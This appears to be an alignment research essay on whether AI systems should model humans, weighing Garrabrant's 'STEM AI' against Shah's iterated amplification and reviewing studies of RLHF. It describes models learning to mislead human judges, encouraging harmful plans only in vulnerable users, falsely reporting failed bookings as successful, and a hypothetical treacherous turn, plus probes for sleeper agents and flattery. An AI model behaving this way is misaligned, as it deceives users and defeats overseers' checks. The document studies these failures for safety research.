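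The boundary might have to exclude reasoning about agents in general, as well as about people. In the discussion after the 2021 conversation, a participant pointed out that a system that understands agents might attack whoever was running it, even without knowing they were human. Garrabrant thought reasoning about agents was already scary, though less so than reasoning about people. He was also unsure whether any very powerful system could do without it. Shah agreed that such reasoning should be excluded, which would leave less useful work inside the boundary.

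### Three meanings of "close"

Garrabrant and Shah both said that modelling people is close to manipulating them. But "close" can mean that the two need the same skills, that a system could easily slip from one into the other, or that an overseer would struggle to tell them apart.

The leading subanswer about the bridge shows how the skills of predicting and manipulating people overlap. If X knows that H becomes alarmed after reading about a collapsed bridge, it can predict H's answer more accurately, and it could use the same fact to push H towards yes. Garrabrant had this overlap in mind when he said in the February comments that an incentive to predict people is also an incentive to learn how to manipulate them. Shah accepted that many of the skills are the same.

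Overlapping skills don't make a system likely to misuse them. A chess network that predicts novices' blunders could help someone set traps for novices, but it would be very unlikely to start manipulating people by itself. The argument about bugs depends on how likely such misuse is. Training X to imitate H's answers makes it less likely than it might otherwise be, because the training doesn't directly reward X for steering H. Garrabrant thought spontaneous manipulation was more likely when the task itself involves people than when people only provide the feedback.

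He cared most about whether an overseer could tell the difference, and a stop-gradient doesn't help with that. An overseer who looked inside X while it wrote about the bridge might find it using its knowledge of H's fears whether it was predicting H's reaction, trying not to alarm H, or trying to alarm H. Even a system that was very unlikely to manipulate anyone would be hard to certify as safe if its internal activity looked the same in all three cases.

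### What a useful system has to know

Shah objects to avoiding human models mainly because people want very specific behaviour from AI systems. A system therefore needs a lot of information about what they want, and a system that understands all of it must have a human model, perhaps an implicit one. He concluded in the Alignment Newsletter that a system without human models wouldn't be very useful, and that people would use other techniques instead.

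For example, if people would accept only one in every million possible transit plans, a system would need about 20 bits of information to pick an acceptable one, since log₂ 1,000,000 is about 20. Running a company would require far more information, because the system would have to satisfy many wishes that nobody thought to mention.

But a system can know what people want without knowing how they judge. The 20 bits might specify a budget and the time of the last bus, and a system that knew only those couldn't work out which arguments would mislead a reviewer. So Shah's argument shows that a useful system needs to know something about people's preferences, but not that it needs to know the psychology that would help it manipulate them. The two kinds of knowledge are harder to separate on broad tasks, where the easiest way to infer unstated wishes may be to understand the people who have them.

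*Thoughts on Human Models* concedes much of this. Explicit instructions usually omit something people care about. A transit network is for people to use, so it is hard to describe the task without describing them, and even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. On some tasks, the best performance may require aspects of human thinking that are hard to separate from human preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant propose having people, or systems that don't model people, turn useful tasks into well-specified problems that don't depend on humans. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to do this for complex tasks.

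Shah partly supported keeping AI systems from modelling people. He favoured coordinating to use AI mainly for things like science and manufacturing, and not for marketing or recommendation engines. He saw this as a choice about which tasks to give AI rather than how to train it.

### Systems that only do science

Garrabrant's alternative was "STEM AI", a system that does science and engineering without modelling people. The case for it depends on three claims: that developers could build such a system, that it would be substantially safer, and that it could do enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI. Garrabrant assigned a moderate probability to STEM AI being significantly easier to align, and a small but not negligible probability to it being enough to protect the world. He still thought the combination was probable enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah was slightly more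 pessimistic about each claim, and guessed that a plan based on iterated amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

It isn't obvious what anyone would do with an AI system kept from modelling people. Kumar and Garrabrant ask how solving a problem such as theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing would lead to a good future. Garrabrant offered a deliberately silly plan in which the system turns Jupiter into a supercomputer and invents a brain scanner, so that people could run HCH itself instead of training a model to approximate it. Joe Collman objected to plans based on a technological lead, because whoever gained that lead would still have to make later AI systems safe.

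Shah's other concern was performance. He cited AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that AI can do some excellent science without learning about people. But he would have bet against training a general scientific reasoner this way, because learning to reason from people seemed much easier.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, so developers can reward a system for difficult work without asking a person to judge it. This partly supports Garrabrant's view that such work may not require human answers as feedback.

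AlphaProof doesn't show that a system could do the same work without any human influence. Its designers started from a pretrained language model, and such models have usually learned a good deal about people from human text. Kumar and Garrabrant had suggested starting instead in virtual worlds generated by software, where they expected a system to be much less likely to develop models of humans. A mathematical system built on a language model might still stay within Garrabrant's boundary if it never used its knowledge of people while searching for a proof. Overseers would then have to monitor what knowledge the system was using as well as what it had learned.

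Shah also thought the balance of risk changes as systems become more capable. A system that is only somewhat smarter than people, and knows nothing about them, probably couldn't carry out a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to act against its overseers. But a system with goals may seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people, and a sufficiently capable system might learn very quickly. With iterated amplification, developers could at least hope to have trained the system to try to help.

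Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on science-only systems forever, since people eventually need AI to take account of human values. Both men saw the approach as a way to postpone the problem, and Shah was fine with that. Garrabrant's boundary might also help overseers notice early if the change Shah feared began, because such a system shouldn't be thinking about people at all. But the monitoring would have to keep working on a system far more capable than its overseers.

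### What training on ratings has taught models

Shah expected X to learn about people and hoped that oversight would be good enough to keep it from manipulating them. Oversight here includes searching for inputs that make a system misbehave, inspecting the concepts a network has learned, and checking what it would have done in other situations. It also depends on people noticing when an answer is misleading. Researchers have tested whether people notice mostly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, or that a second network predicts they would rate highly. The results are therefore most relevant to the version of iterated amplification in which H scores X's answers.

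In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's work from before and after this training. Thirty-five people had three minutes each to check an answer about a long story, and ten students had ten minutes to check a program. The table shows how often they accepted incorrect work.

| Task | Source of the reward in training | Wrong work accepted before | Wrong work accepted after |
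|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story | A network trained on people's judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a story | A network trained on general preferences between chatbots' answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the models' work more often after training, but the models hardly became more accurate. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and their programs were harder to read but often passed the tests the students wrote. The students put in slightly more effort than before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actually being correct, the models misled people far less often.

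These figures also show that human audits become less informative after training. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and people approve 80% of the right ones. With the first row's figures, the chance that an approved answer is right would fall from 66% before training to 55% after it.

Later work casts serious doubt on the story experiments. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the story at all. Under those conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly and can increase its reward only by sounding convincing. When they repeated the original training, the resulting models chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

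Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward network, full stories, a newer model and instructions to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the problem didn't return, even though accuracy stayed close to chance. Something else they changed, such as the model, must also have mattered. They didn't repeat the study with human judges.

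The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that many developers cut long inputs to save computation, and that withholding the story imitated people who have no time to check a long document. The second point is relevant to H, who also has to judge questions without reading everything. But it narrows the result to showing that training favoured persuasion when neither the model nor the judge could tell what was right. Iterated amplification is supposed to prevent that situation by splitting the material into pieces H can check. The programming result may be more robust. The software also cut off about a third of those problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

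They accept that rewarding human approval can reward misleading people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. In the experiments of *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to above 80%. But in a test about selling products, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the paper measured, including paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

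### Picking out the people who can be misled

A model that knows something about each user can be more selective. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, these users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and still gave everyone else good advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible.

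Anyone who read 100 random conversations with this model would have a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Williams and colleagues also mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but the harmful advice persisted even when they made up 75% of the data.

In another setting, a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather. This was harder to detect, since mentioning the weather might have been honest advice. The example supports Garrabrant's view that it is difficult to separate acceptable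 from unacceptable ways of influencing people.

All of these users were simulated, and some of the set-ups were unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. They also think paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the particular person who will rate it and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. That protection is weaker in iterated amplification, where H writes the subquestions that X answers. A subquestion such as "Could the bridge collapse like the one in the news?" reveals that H is worried. If H then rated X's answers, X could learn to adapt them to H's state of mind.

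### Looking inside the model

If a model's outputs can look innocent, overseers might do better to examine what it believes about the user. Williams and colleagues tried this by having a trained model write out its reasoning before answering two versions of the same user, one dependent on the chatbot and one independent. Its reasoning changed with the user, and it often justified manipulating the dependent one as being for that person's own good. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion about its intentions.

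Probes avoid this problem by working on a network's internal activity. Karvonen's chess probes could estimate a player's strength, so a network's representation of a person can be readable when it concerns a simple trait. It is harder to find out how the network uses that representation. Wen and colleagues tested a kind of probe that was almost perfect (AUROC 99.3%) at recognising a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On programs from their own RLHF model, the probe did little better than guessing.

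The second model may still have contained a sign of deception that a different probe could have found, so *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats such a null result as a failure to transfer from one kind of case to another. The model also may not have known its programs were wrong, in which case the network would have contained no hidden knowledge of the errors for any probe to find, even though the result misled people.

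The evidence on flattery is more encouraging. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares what happens inside models when they agree with a user's mistake and when they lie. Both behaviours rely partly on the same attention heads, the components that move information between words. Meta's update from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 reduced this kind of agreement roughly tenfold in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the share of heads involved in both behaviours barely changed. In two smaller models, extra training against flattery reduced it from 28% to 2% and from 52% to 28%, but probes still transferred between flattery and lying almost exactly as well as before.

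An internal warning sign that survives such training could help overseers, which supports Shah's optimism. But the same result means that better behaviour doesn't show that the underlying mechanism is gone, and a model might use it again in situations that training didn't cover.

A probe for lying would also miss some of the manipulation that worries Garrabrant, because when X mentions a collapsed bridge to alarm H, everything it writes may be true. Overseers could instead measure the effect of mentioning the collapse by showing some people the subanswer with it and others the same subanswer without it. If 95% of the first group and 60% of the second wanted to replace the bridge, mentioning the collapse had a large influence. But an honest warning about a real danger could change people's answers just as much.
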